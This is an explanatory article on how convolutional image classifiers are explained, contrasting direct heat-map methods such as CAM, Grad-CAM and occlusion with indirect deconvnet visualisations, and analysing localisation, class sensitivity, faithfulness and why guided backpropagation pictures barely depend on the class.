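# Direct and indirect explanations of image classifiers: class activation maps and deconvolution-based visualisation

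## What direct and indirect explanations are

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, usually with a probability. For most of the 2010s, the standard image classifier was the convolutional neural network, which learns its numerical weights from labelled photographs. No programmer writes its rules, so nobody can find out why it labelled a photograph "dog" by reading its code. Researchers instead make pictures from the network's internal numbers and offer them as explanations.

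Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, made two such pictures for a photograph of a dog and some faces. For the first, they took the pattern detector in the last convolutional layer that responded most strongly to the photograph and traced its response back to the pixels. This picture showed the faces. For the second, they slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. The probability fell when the square covered the dog. The first picture alone could mislead a viewer into thinking that the faces had produced the label. The network combines many detectors to reach a label, so the one that responds most strongly need not matter most. Similarly, in a photograph of a car, the strongest detector responded to some text on the bodywork, while the label depended mostly on the wheel.

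The grey-square map is a direct explanation because it marks the parts of the image that led to the label. The picture of the faces is an indirect explanation because it shows what activates a part of the network, and the viewer has to work out how that relates to the label.

### From pixels to a label

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, called a kernel or filter, across its input. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the results. In an example from *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, the input is a 3 by 3 grid holding the numbers 0 to 8 in reading order, and the kernel is a 2 by 2 grid holding 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the top left corner, the sum is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43, and the four sums form a 2 by 2 grid called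 the kernel's feature map.

A feature map records where a pattern occurs. The same chapter applies a kernel with the two weights 1 and −1 to an image of a black band on a white ground. The output is 1 along the edge where white turns to black, −1 along the edge where black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else. Turning the image on its side makes the output 0 throughout, because this kernel responds only to vertical edges. In a real network, training sets the weights, and a layer has many kernels. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96, each 7 by 7 pixels.

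Two operations usually follow. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, so in the example above it keeps the white-to-black edge and erases the other. Max pooling then divides the feature map into small neighbourhoods and keeps only the largest number from each. This shrinks the map and discards the exact position of each maximum, which makes the process hard to run backwards.

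Each later layer takes the previous layer's feature maps as its input, so its kernels respond to combinations of earlier patterns. Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020), in *CNN Explainer*, a teaching tool for beginners, give edges as a typical early feature and car headlights as a typical late one. The region of the image that can affect a given activation, its receptive field, grows from layer to layer. In the textbook example, a second 2 by 2 kernel applied to the 2 by 2 feature map gives a single number that depends on all nine original inputs. Zeiler and Fergus's convolutional layers turn an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 feature maps of only 6 by 6 cells, so a heat map made from a grid of that size can only be coarse.

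The final layers turn these feature maps into one number per class, the class score $S_c$ (also called a logit). A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

Most explanation methods use a class's score rather than its probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justify this choice in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by noting that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Suppose there are two classes, with scores of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". The probability of "dog" is 73%. If the cat score drops to 0, the probability of "dog" rises to 88%, although the evidence for a dog has not changed.

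The last piece of machinery is the gradient. The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, computes it for every pixel in one pass from the output back to the input. Simonyan and colleagues' case for using it as an explanation starts from a much simpler classifier. If the score were just a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would tell us how much its pixel counted. A deep network's score is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to any particular image $I_0$ one can approximate it by one:

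$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A large entry in $w$ means that a small change to the corresponding pixel changes the score a lot. A gradient saliency map displays the sizes of these entries as an image. The approximation holds only for small changes, so the map does not show what would happen if the whole dog disappeared.

### The definitions and the table

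The terms come from AlRegib and Prabhushankar's (2022) review article, *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, which defines indirect explanations as visualisations that "require further deductions regarding the network and its outputs". Their example is Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet, a reversed copy of the network that maps one chosen activation back to the pixels. An engineer who learns from it that a kernel responds to faces still has to find out how much that kernel affects the score for "dog", and whether it raises or lowers it. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) had already criticised this gap in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They wrote that work such as the deconvnet gives an incomplete picture because it analyses the convolutional layers and ignores the fully connected layers that follow.

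AlRegib and Prabhushankar define direct explanations as localisation maps. The prototype is Zhou and colleagues' class activation map (CAM), which sums the last convolutional layer's feature maps, each multiplied by its weight for a given class. The definition rests on the argument that a network trained only to name objects also learns to locate them.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe a direct explanation both as a map of where the recognised object is and as a map of all the regions used in the prediction. These maps match only if the network relies on the object. In a lecture the following year, *Visual Explainability in Machine Learning*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023) used a well-known counterexample: a wolf-or-dog classifier that had learned to detect snow because all its training photographs of wolves had snow in them. An accurate map of what led that network to the label "wolf"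 would mark the snow, not the wolf.

The 2022 article sorts seventeen methods under three headings, because its authors add "targeted" explanations for newer methods that address a more specific question. These are the entries that matter most here, with a few others for comparison:

| Method | What the viewer sees | Heading in the 2022 article |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet ("deconvolution") | The pattern in the image behind one activation | Indirect |
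| Inverted representations | An image rebuilt from a layer's activations | Indirect |
| Guided backpropagation | Fine detail from a backward pass with extra filtering at each ReLU | Direct |
| CAM | A heat map for one class | Direct |
| RISE | A heat map from the network's outputs on many masked copies of the image | Direct |
| Grad-CAM | A heat map for one class, with weights taken from gradients | Targeted |
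| Contrast-CAM | A heat map for one class as against another | Targeted |

The distinction between CAM and Grad-CAM is hard to defend. AlRegib and Prabhushankar give Grad-CAM a new heading because it can produce a map for any class, even one with no object in the image. CAM can do this too. Zhou and colleagues show CAM maps for the top five predictions on a photograph of a domed building, and the map for "dome" covers the rounded upper part while the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part. AlRegib and Prabhushankar also use Grad-CAM to explain why the network gave its label, which is the purpose they give for direct explanations.

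The line between direct and indirect explanations is no clearer. The 2023 lecture puts the deconvnet in both categories. One slide lists it under indirect explanations, as a way of visualising activations in the middle layers. That slide wrongly describes it as a trained decoder; Zeiler and Fergus did not train it and used it only as a probe. A later slide lists "deconvnet backpropagation" under direct explanations, beside the gradient saliency map. The lecture also lists guided backpropagation under direct explanations, with the objection that it reconstructs the input without explaining the decision. That sounds much more like an indirect explanation.

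The slides give no reason for the double listing, but there is a sensible one. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet's backward procedure is the same as computing a gradient, except in how it treats the ReLU, so it can start anywhere in the network. If it starts from a kernel in the middle, the picture is about that kernel, and the viewer has to work out how the kernel relates to the label. If it starts from a class score, the picture is at least meant to be about the label, though it may still have little to do with that class. "Direct" and "indirect" therefore better describe how a method is used than the method itself.

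### Who can read them, and what they leave out

Prabhushankar and AlRegib also separate the two kinds by audience. In the lecture, they say a person needs to know the model, its parameters and its training data to understand an indirect explanation, which makes such explanations "only accessible to a few". They list the knowledge required for a direct explanation as "None".

A heat map spares the viewer some deductions about the network but still requires some about the image. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) discuss a heat map for a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird with a flat beak. The map highlights the head and body, but they point out that the viewer must still recognise that the beak and the round pink body are what matter there. The map cannot separate colour from shape. A heat map also depends on technical assumptions that a layperson who finds it easy to read does not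 know. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among the input's features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method makes assumptions, and that a heat map has meaning only relative to them.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar also object that both direct and indirect explanations justify a decision after the network has made it and answer only "Why P?", where P is the label. An ornithologist may want to know why a bird is a spoonbill rather than a flamingo. A map that highlights the bird's pink body doesn't help, because flamingos have the same pink body, but the spoonbill's lack of an S-shaped neck would tell the two apart. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism and adds that whether an explanation is useful also depends on how broad the question is. Fur texture may be a good answer to "why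 a husky and not a shih-tzu?" and a useless one to "why a dog and not a cat?".

This criticism seems right about "Why P?" but weaker about timing, since a contrastive map also comes after the decision. AlRegib and Prabhushankar label all three of their categories "observed" for that reason. A more specific question also doesn't help if the answer is unreliable. If a map fails to show why the network classified an image as a spoonbill, asking "why spoonbill rather than flamingo?" will not make the map trustworthy.

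### Localisation, class sensitivity and faithfulness

People who call an explanation good may mean that it locates the object, depends on the class in question, or reflects what the network used. An explanation can have one of these properties without the others.

Localisation is the easiest to measure, because people can draw an outline around an object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its strongest pixel falls inside the outline. However, people can't outline the evidence inside a network. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that if a classifier uses an object's surroundings, a map that faithfully marks them will lose points.

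Class sensitivity can be tested without object outlines, by checking whether the map changes when a different class is chosen for the same image. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) compares the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) set a harder test using the two most probable classes. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map and tested whether the typical overlap was below half. Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet-201 but failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large. It also failed on DenseNet-201 when they took the maps from a different layer. Some of that overlap may be legitimate, since a network's top two classes are often two names for the same object, such as two breeds for one dog. This would be a much weaker justification for identical maps of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes.

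Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network used, whether or not it looks sensible to people. Saying that an explanation shows what "led to the decision" implies that it is faithful, but faithfulness is the hardest property to test. The usual approach is to alter the image and measure how the class probability changes. A deletion score measures how fast the probability falls as one removes pixels in the order that the map ranks them, and an insertion score measures how fast it recovers as one puts them back. Both scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels, and an image with many pixels replaced is unlike the training data, so the network may respond oddly for reasons unrelated to the map.

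A brain-scan study shows that better localisation is poor evidence of greater faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell three types of tumour apart on 3,064 scans from 233 patients. They then trained it again with an added incentive for its Grad-CAM maps to stay consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. The share of maps whose strongest pixel fell on the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. Faithfulness showed no such gain. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third measure stayed at 0.57. These changes are small next to the variation between test groups, and the study used one dataset and one random seed, so it cannot show that faithfulness stayed the same.

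A method can also be faithful without being sensitive to class. On VGG-19, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM, two relatives of Grad-CAM, failed Williamson and colleagues' class test. Yet removing the pixels they marked lowered the network's confidence more than removing those marked by CASE, which Williamson and colleagues designed to pass the test. Regions that support several classes can strongly affect the score without helping to distinguish between those classes.

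Mixing up these properties leads to wrong conclusions about what failed. AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe a chest scan from a COVID patient on which two heat maps missed the diseased region. One of the maps still did better on deletion and insertion, which they present as a failure of the metrics. But they also conclude that the network had learned to classify correctly from the wrong features. If so, a faithful map should miss the diseased region, and the fault lay in the network rather than the metrics.

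Indirect explanations need slightly different tests. A picture of what excites a kernel has no class to vary, and it can be faithful to the kernel but misleading about the label. Zeiler and Fergus used their grey square to test whether the deconvnet picture was faithful to the kernel. When the square covered the structure shown in the picture, activity in that feature map dropped sharply, so the picture did show what the kernel was responding to. In the photograph with the dog, the kernel was responding to the faces.

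## The 2013 deconvnet: tracing one activation back to the pixels

A kernel in the first layer of a network is easy to inspect. Its weights multiply the red, green and blue values of a small image patch, so one can print them as a small colour picture. Kernels in later layers multiply the feature maps of the layer below, and printing their weights shows nothing a person would recognise. Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvnet to interpret these later kernels.

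### The procedure

The network first processes the photograph in the usual way. Whenever a max-pooling layer keeps the largest number from a neighbourhood, the program records which cell the number came from. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. The researcher then chooses an activation, which is one number at one position in one feature map, and sets every other activation in that layer to zero. From there, the deconvnet goes down through the layers, with three steps for each:

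1. Unpooling puts each number back in the cell that the switch recorded and fills the other cells with zeros.
2. Rectifying replaces negative numbers with zero, as the ReLU does on the way up.
3. Filtering slides the layer's own kernels over the result, each flipped vertically and horizontally. This gives an estimate of the feature maps one layer down.

At the bottom, the estimate has the size of the original image, and the researcher displays it as a picture.

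The reversal is only approximate. Unpooling can't recover the smaller numbers that pooling discarded, and a flipped kernel does not exactly undo a convolution. Some layers of the network also rescale their activations to even out differences between feature maps, and the deconvnet skips this rescaling.

Zeiler and Fergus justify the rectifying step by noting that a feature map has no negative values after a ReLU, so an estimate of that map shouldn't either. In a footnote to the published version, they say they also tried the rule for an ordinary gradient, which keeps a value only where the ReLU let one through in the forward pass. The resulting pictures were much less clear. Clearer pictures are useful for looking at features, but they are not necessarily more accurate.

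### A worked example

The example image is a single row of five pixels with the values 1, 1, 3, 1 and 1, and the kernel has the weights −1 and 2. The first four rows of the table show the network's forward pass, and the last four show the deconvnet tracing the larger of the two results back to the pixels.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 3, 1, 1 |
| Apply the kernel (−1, 2) | 1, 5, −1, 1 |
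| ReLU | 1, 5, 0, 1 |
| Max pooling in pairs | 5, 1 |
| Keep the 5 and set the rest to zero | 5, 0 |
| Unpool | 0, 5, 0, 0 |
| Rectify | 0, 5, 0, 0 |
| Filter with the flipped kernel (2, −1) | 0, −5, 10, 0, 0 |

Unpooling puts the 5 in the second cell because the switch recorded that position. Filtering then amounts to multiplying the original kernel by 5 and writing the result at the two pixels the kernel covered when it produced the 5. The picture is dark at the second pixel and bright at the third, which matches the jump in the image from 1 to 3. The picture's values at these pixels, −5 and 10, differ from the pixels' contributions to the activation, which were −1 × 1 = −1 and 2 × 3 = 6.

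Tracing the 1 instead gives 0, 0, 0, −1, 2. This picture also shows a jump in brightness, but the last two pixels of the image are both 1. The kernel produced a small activation there only because its weights add up to more than zero. With a single layer, the picture is always a copy of the kernel, and the image determines only its position and strength.

In a deep network, the pictures look much more like the photograph, largely because each pooling layer on the way down uses the switches to put values back where that photograph had its maxima. A deconvnet picture therefore does not directly show what a kernel has learned, as Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). They tried the method on a network without max pooling, and so without switches. It gave usable patterns for the first three layers but no sharp, recognisable structure for higher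 ones. They argue that a high-level kernel responds to many different versions of a thing, so no single pattern can represent it. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) also traces the image-specific detail in deconvnet pictures to max pooling.

Rectifying changed nothing in the example, but it matters once there is a second layer. Suppose a second kernel, with weights 1 and −1, takes the pooled values 5 and 1 and produces 5 − 1 = 4. Tracing the 4 back gives 4 and −4 for the pooled values, and unpooling turns these into 0, 4, 0, −4. Rectifying then sets the −4 to 0, and the final picture is 0, −4, 8, 0, 0. The last two pixels are blank even though they had reduced the activation from 5 to 4. The backward pass drops such negative evidence at every ReLU.

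### What the top nine activations showed

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, divided into 1,000 classes. They then randomly selected feature maps from convolutional layers 2 to 5. For each map, they found the nine strongest activations among the validation images, which the network had not trained on, and ran the deconvnet on each activation separately. They printed the resulting pictures beside the corresponding patches of the photographs.

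The maps in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Layer 4 had maps for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had maps for whole objects in varying poses, including keyboards and dogs. The nine pictures for a map usually resembled each other more than the nine patches did, because the patches also contained whatever else was in that part of the photograph.

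One map in layer 5 shows why this is useful. Its nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the deconvnet pictures showed that the map was detecting the grass in the background rather than the objects in the foreground.

This is a real but limited discovery about the network. A layer-5 map has 13 by 13 cells before pooling, so it produces about 8.5 million activations over the 50,000 validation images, and the figure shows nine of them. The map may respond more weakly to many other things, and those responses also feed into the next layer. The pictures also don't show which class scores the grass raises or lowers.

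Zeiler and Fergus also followed some maps through training by tracing each map's strongest activation at intervals. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50. They concluded that one should train such a network until it has fully converged. A picture sometimes changed abruptly between stages because a different photograph now produced the strongest activation, so an abrupt change need not mean that the kernel had suddenly learned something new.

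### Repairing the 2012 network

The method's best-known practical result is an improvement to the network that won Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton the 2012 ImageNet contest. Zeiler and Fergus found two faults in its first two layers. The first-layer kernels picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and the second-layer pictures contained aliasing, which is false patterns caused by sampling fine detail too coarsely. They blamed the first layer's stride (the number of pixels a kernel moves between positions), which at 4 skipped too much of the image.

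They reduced the first-layer kernels from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The aliasing disappeared, and the new first layer had more distinct kernels and fewer "dead" ones, which do not respond to the input. A picture can reveal dead kernels without identifying the cause. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, suggest that it could be poor starting weights or a learning rate that was too high.

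The contest's usual measure was top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label was not among the network's five most probable. Zeiler and Fergus's copy of the 2012 network had a top-5 error of 18.1% on the validation images, and the altered network had 16.5%. Top-1 error, which counts only the most probable label, fell from 40.5% to 38.4%. A combination of six networks had a top-5 error of 14.8% on the test images, compared with 16.4% for the five-network combination from 2012.

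It is unclear how much of this improvement came from using the deconvnet. Finding the aliasing in the second layer required a way of tracing activations back to the pixels, but the other fault was visible in the first-layer kernels, which can be printed directly. Zeiler and Fergus changed the kernel size and the stride together and do not report the effect of each. Their network also had denser connections in layers 3 to 5 than the original, which Krizhevsky and colleagues had split across two graphics processors. Adding more kernels to those layers lowered the top-5 error by another half a percentage point, to 16.0%, and they do not mention any picture that suggested this change.

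The next contest also gives mixed evidence. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, Zeiler won the classification task with an entry under the name Clarifai, with an error of 11.7% using only the contest's training data and 11.2% using extra data. A joint entry by Zeiler and Fergus had an error of 13.5%. According to the descriptions of both entries, the deconvnet helped in choosing the architecture. However, Andrew Howard, who did not mention visualisation, reached 13.6% by adding more varied versions of the training images and combining networks that worked at different resolutions. The deconvnet seems to have been useful for design, but other methods could achieve similar gains.

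### Covering the image with a grey square

The grey-square test of Zeiler and Fergus is known as occlusion. If $x$ is a photograph and $x_{(i)}$ is the same photograph with the square at position $i$, the effect on the probability of class $c$ is

$$R_i = P_c(x) - P_c(x_{(i)})$$

A large positive value means the network was much less confident without that part of the image. Plotting the values for all positions gives a heat map. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) classes this method as one that treats the network as a black box, since it needs only the inputs and outputs. The deconvnet uses the network's own structure.

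In their central example, Zeiler and Fergus moved the square across three photographs. At each position they measured the network's output and the total activity in the layer-5 feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They also used the deconvnet to visualise that map.

| Correct label | What the strongest layer-5 map responded to | What the correct label depended on most |
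|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car wheel | Text on the car | The wheel |
| Afghan hound | The faces | The dog |

For the Pomeranian, the deconvnet picture would have been a correct explanation of the label, because covering the dog's face reduced both the activity in the map and the probability of "Pomeranian". When the square covered the face but left a nearby ball visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

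They would have been wrong about the car and the Afghan hound. Each deconvnet picture correctly shows what its map responded to, but not whether that feature mattered for the label.

Three photographs can show that such mismatches happen, but not how often, and Zeiler and Fergus do not report a count over a larger set. They also conclude from the same examples that the network locates objects instead of relying on their surroundings. Three photographs are weak evidence for that, especially since one of the network's feature maps responds to background grass.

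The same square gives a direct explanation if the researcher records the class probability, and an indirect one if they record the activity in a feature map. In the 2013 version of the paper, Zeiler and Fergus also used the indirect kind to compare photographs of five dogs. They covered the left eye, the right eye, the nose or a random part of each photograph, and checked whether the activations changed in the same direction for every dog. On their measure of inconsistency, the eyes and nose scored between 0.067 and 0.079 in layer 5, compared with 0.107 for random parts. This suggests that layer 5 represents a dog's eye similarly across photographs, although five dogs is a very small sample. The difference almost disappeared in layer 7.

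### How far to trust the square

The case against reading the deconvnet pictures as explanations of the label depends on the occlusion test, which has its own weaknesses. One is that the size of the square affects the result. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares maps made with squares of several sizes and finds that only the larger ones produce a map focused on the main subject. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chooses 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

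Grün and colleagues found that the square's colour also changed which features seemed important. A plain square has sharp edges, and convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, so the square may add a feature as well as hide one. Filling it with random pixels reduces this risk. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) mentions another remedy, inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible image content.

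A more basic limitation is that the test covers one region at a time. If a car has two visible wheels and the network needs only one to recognise a wheel, covering either will barely change the probability, and the map will mark neither as important. Methods based on Shapley values, a game-theory method of dividing credit, avoid this by testing many combinations of covered regions, which takes much more computation. Even the simple test is slow compared with the deconvnet's single backward pass. The experiments in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) needed 2,025 masked copies of each image.

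These weaknesses do not overturn the result for the text on the car. The square was the same size and colour over the text and the wheel, so its general effect on the network can't easily explain the difference. The one-region limitation does narrow the conclusion to the text mattering less than the wheel while the rest of the photograph was visible. Occlusion remains in use because it measures the output itself, and *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses it as the baseline for faithfulness for that reason.

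### Why the strongest feature may not matter

A small calculation shows how the most active map can matter less than another. Suppose that the score for "Afghan hound" depends on only two maps. The face map has an activity of 10 and a weight of 0.1 for this class, and the dog map has an activity of 6 and a weight of 2. The score is

$$0.1 \times 10 + 2 \times 6 = 13$$

Covering the faces lowers the score by 1 point and covering the dog lowers it by 12, although the face map is more active. If the face map's weight were −0.5, the faces would count against the label, and covering them would raise the score by 5. The deconvnet picture would look the same with either weight, because the deconvnet works downwards from the activation and doesn't use the weights above that layer.

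Something like this may have happened in the car photograph. At some positions of the grey square, "racer", "cab" or "police van" replaced "car wheel" as the label, and all three are vehicles that often have writing on them. A map that detects text could help the network recognise them and still contribute little to "car wheel". The figure does not test this, but it would explain why a network trained to tell classes apart responded so strongly to the text.

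The choice of the strongest map is also partly arbitrary. Doubling the weights and bias (the constant added to each sum) of any layer-5 kernel, and halving the weights that the next layer applies to its feature map, leaves every output of the network unchanged, because ReLU and max pooling both give exactly double when their inputs double. But the kernel's activations are then twice as large, so its map may become the strongest in the layer. A researcher who always traces the strongest map could therefore get different pictures from two networks that classify every image identically.

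### The missing layers

Layer 5, the last convolutional layer in Zeiler and Fergus's network, passes on 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each lie between this output and the label. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer before, so the first of these layers alone has about 38 million weights. Zhou and colleagues object that the deconvnet work gives an incomplete picture because it ignores these layers. They made the same criticism of their own earlier paper, which had found object detectors in the convolutional layers of a network trained to recognise scenes.

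Another of Zeiler and Fergus's experiments bears on this objection but does not settle it. When they removed both fully connected layers from their copy of the 2012 network and retrained it, the top-5 error rose from 18.1% to 22.4%, which they called a slight increase given that these layers held most of the network's parameters. Removing two of the middle convolutional layers had about the same effect (22.1%). This suggests that the convolutional layers can provide most of the network's accuracy. However, the retrained network had learned new kernels to make up for the missing layers, so the experiment does not show what the fully connected layers contributed to a particular label in the original.

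A better reply is that Zeiler and Fergus built the deconvnet for a different stated purpose, which was to show which inputs excite individual feature maps and to diagnose problems with the model. It exposed the aliasing in the second layer, and the fully connected layers were irrelevant to that diagnosis. To find out what the label depended on, they covered parts of the image with a grey square, which tests the whole network, including the fully connected layers. The criticism therefore applies to the deconvnet pictures but not to the occlusion maps in the same paper.

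This reply does not cover Zeiler and Fergus's further claim that, because they trained the network to tell classes apart, the reconstructions "implicitly show which parts of the input image are discriminative". That may be true if it means that a feature helps to distinguish some classes from others. But if it is about the label of the particular photograph, it conflicts with their own results for the car and the Afghan hound.

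The published version adds the caveat that the method shows only a single activation, not the joint activity of a layer. Other researchers later tried to address this limitation by reconstructing an image from all of a layer's activations at once. Starting the backward pass from a class score also brings in the fully connected layers, but the resulting image changes surprisingly little from one class to another.

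## Why deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures barely depend on the class

When a deconvnet starts from a class score, its picture for "dog" is almost identical to its picture for "cat". The same is true of guided backpropagation, a later method that gives much sharper pictures. This happens because of how both methods handle the ReLU.

### Three ways back through a ReLU

As Simonyan and colleagues showed, a deconvnet pass differs from an ordinary gradient only at the ReLU. The gradient drops the signal wherever the ReLU's forward input was negative, because a small change to such an input leaves the output at zero. The deconvnet ignores the forward input and drops the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation drops it in either case. If $x$ is the forward input and $R$ is the signal from above, the three rules pass down

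$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:}\quad & R \cdot \mathbb{1}[x>0] \\
\text{deconvnet:}\quad & R \cdot \mathbb{1}[R>0] \\
\text{guided backpropagation:}\quad & R \cdot \mathbb{1}[x>0] \cdot \mathbb{1}[R>0]
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\ ]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Here is an example with three units:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 |
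| Signal from above | −4 | 5 | 6 |
| Gradient passes down | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Deconvnet passes down | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation passes down | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The −4 means that a stronger response from unit A would lower the score, and only the gradient keeps this negative evidence. Unit B was inactive, so it added nothing to the score, but the deconvnet still passes on its 5.

Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, point out that only the gradient has an immediate interpretation.

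### Noisy maps and sharp pictures

Simonyan and colleagues showed only the largest of the three colour channels' values at each pixel in their gradient saliency maps of colour photographs. They tested the maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where programs had to draw a box around the object. They sampled the object's colours from the top 5% of pixels in the map and the background's from the bottom 30%, and a segmentation program used these samples to divide the image. Their error was 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%, but their network had learned only from image labels, while the winner's method had used more detailed supervision.

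This is a good result for localisation, but it does not test class sensitivity. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a map that marked the main object for every class would do just as well.

Springenberg and colleagues devised guided backpropagation for their network without max pooling, which lacked the switches that the deconvnet relies on. They wanted to block signals from units that reduce the activation under study. The method gave sharp pictures even for the last layers. When they replaced the trained network's strides with max pooling to give the deconvnet its switches, guided backpropagation still produced better-looking pictures. Its pictures were also cleaner than the deconvnet's on a network trained with max pooling.

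All of these comparisons judged the pictures by eye. Grün and colleagues also judged by eye that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures of the features that mattered for classification. They compared four networks and found that those with lower error rates had more sharply focused pictures. From this they concluded that these networks used more focused features to classify images, which follows only if the pictures show what the classification depended on.

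### How a random network returns the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel tested this assumption in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018). They began with a network of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, with random weights. This network has not been trained to recognise cats or any other class, but guided backpropagation still produces a recognisable copy of the input photograph.

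A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that a patch of the image has two pixels, with values 1 and 0, and that the layer has eight kernels. The weights for "dog" are exactly the opposite of those for "cat":

| Kernel | Response after the ReLU | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2, −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
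| −1, −2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1, 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −2, −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −2, 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

For "cat", guided backpropagation adds up the kernels that responded and have a positive weight, which are (1, 2) and (2, −1). The other methods add up different selections:

| Method | Picture for "cat" | Picture for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 2 | 0, −2 |
| Deconvnet without pooling | 0, 2 | 0, −2 |
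| Guided backpropagation | 3, 1 | 3, −1 |

The gradients for the two classes are exact opposites, but the guided pictures resemble each other. Both also resemble the patch, with a bright first pixel and a second pixel much closer to zero. A kernel responds to this patch only if its first weight is positive, so any selection of the responding kernels adds up to a bright first pixel. Their second weights are negative as often as positive, so they tend to cancel out, and they do so more completely when there are more kernels.

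The general argument is the same. Let $y$ be a patch, $w_i$ the kernels and $v_i$ the weight that links kernel $i$ at that position to the chosen class. The guided picture of the patch is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(v_i,0)\; w_i\; \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0] \;\approx\; \frac{N c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

if there are many kernels and all the weights come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The class enters only through the weights $v_i$. With many kernels, the average of $\max(v_i,0)$ is practically the same for every class, so the class disappears from the result.

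The gradient uses $v_i$ in place of $\max(v_i,0)$. Because $v_i$ averages to zero, the patches cancel out and leave noise. The deconvnet keeps $\max(v_i,0)$ but doesn't require the kernel to have responded, so the kernels point in all directions and also average to noise. Recovering the image therefore requires both of guided backpropagation's filters.

The number of kernels needed depends on their size. Nie and colleagues estimate that it takes at most a few thousand kernels to bring the error below 0.1 if each covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, and so has 27 weights. Each unit in a fully connected layer has a weight for every pixel in the image, so far more units are needed. In their experiments, a convolutional layer with 64 kernels gave a better picture than a fully connected layer with 70,000 units, even though they had shrunk the image for the fully connected layer.

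### From the theorem to a trained network

Only part of the theory has a proof, and the part about trained networks, which matters most in practice, has the least support:

| Network | Guided backpropagation returns | Deconvnet returns | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one convolutional layer | The image | Noise | Theorems for a large number of kernels |
| The same with max pooling | The image | Roughly the image | Approximation |
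| Random and deep, with max pooling | The image | Roughly the image | A proposition that treats dependent quantities as independent |
| Trained, with max pooling | A filtered image | A filtered image | Approximation and experiments |

The theorem for guided backpropagation assumes that all patches of the original image have the same length. It needs this assumption because the formula above divides $y$ by its own length, so every patch comes back at the same strength. In a real photograph the lengths differ, so faint patches come back too strong, but the result is still recognisable.

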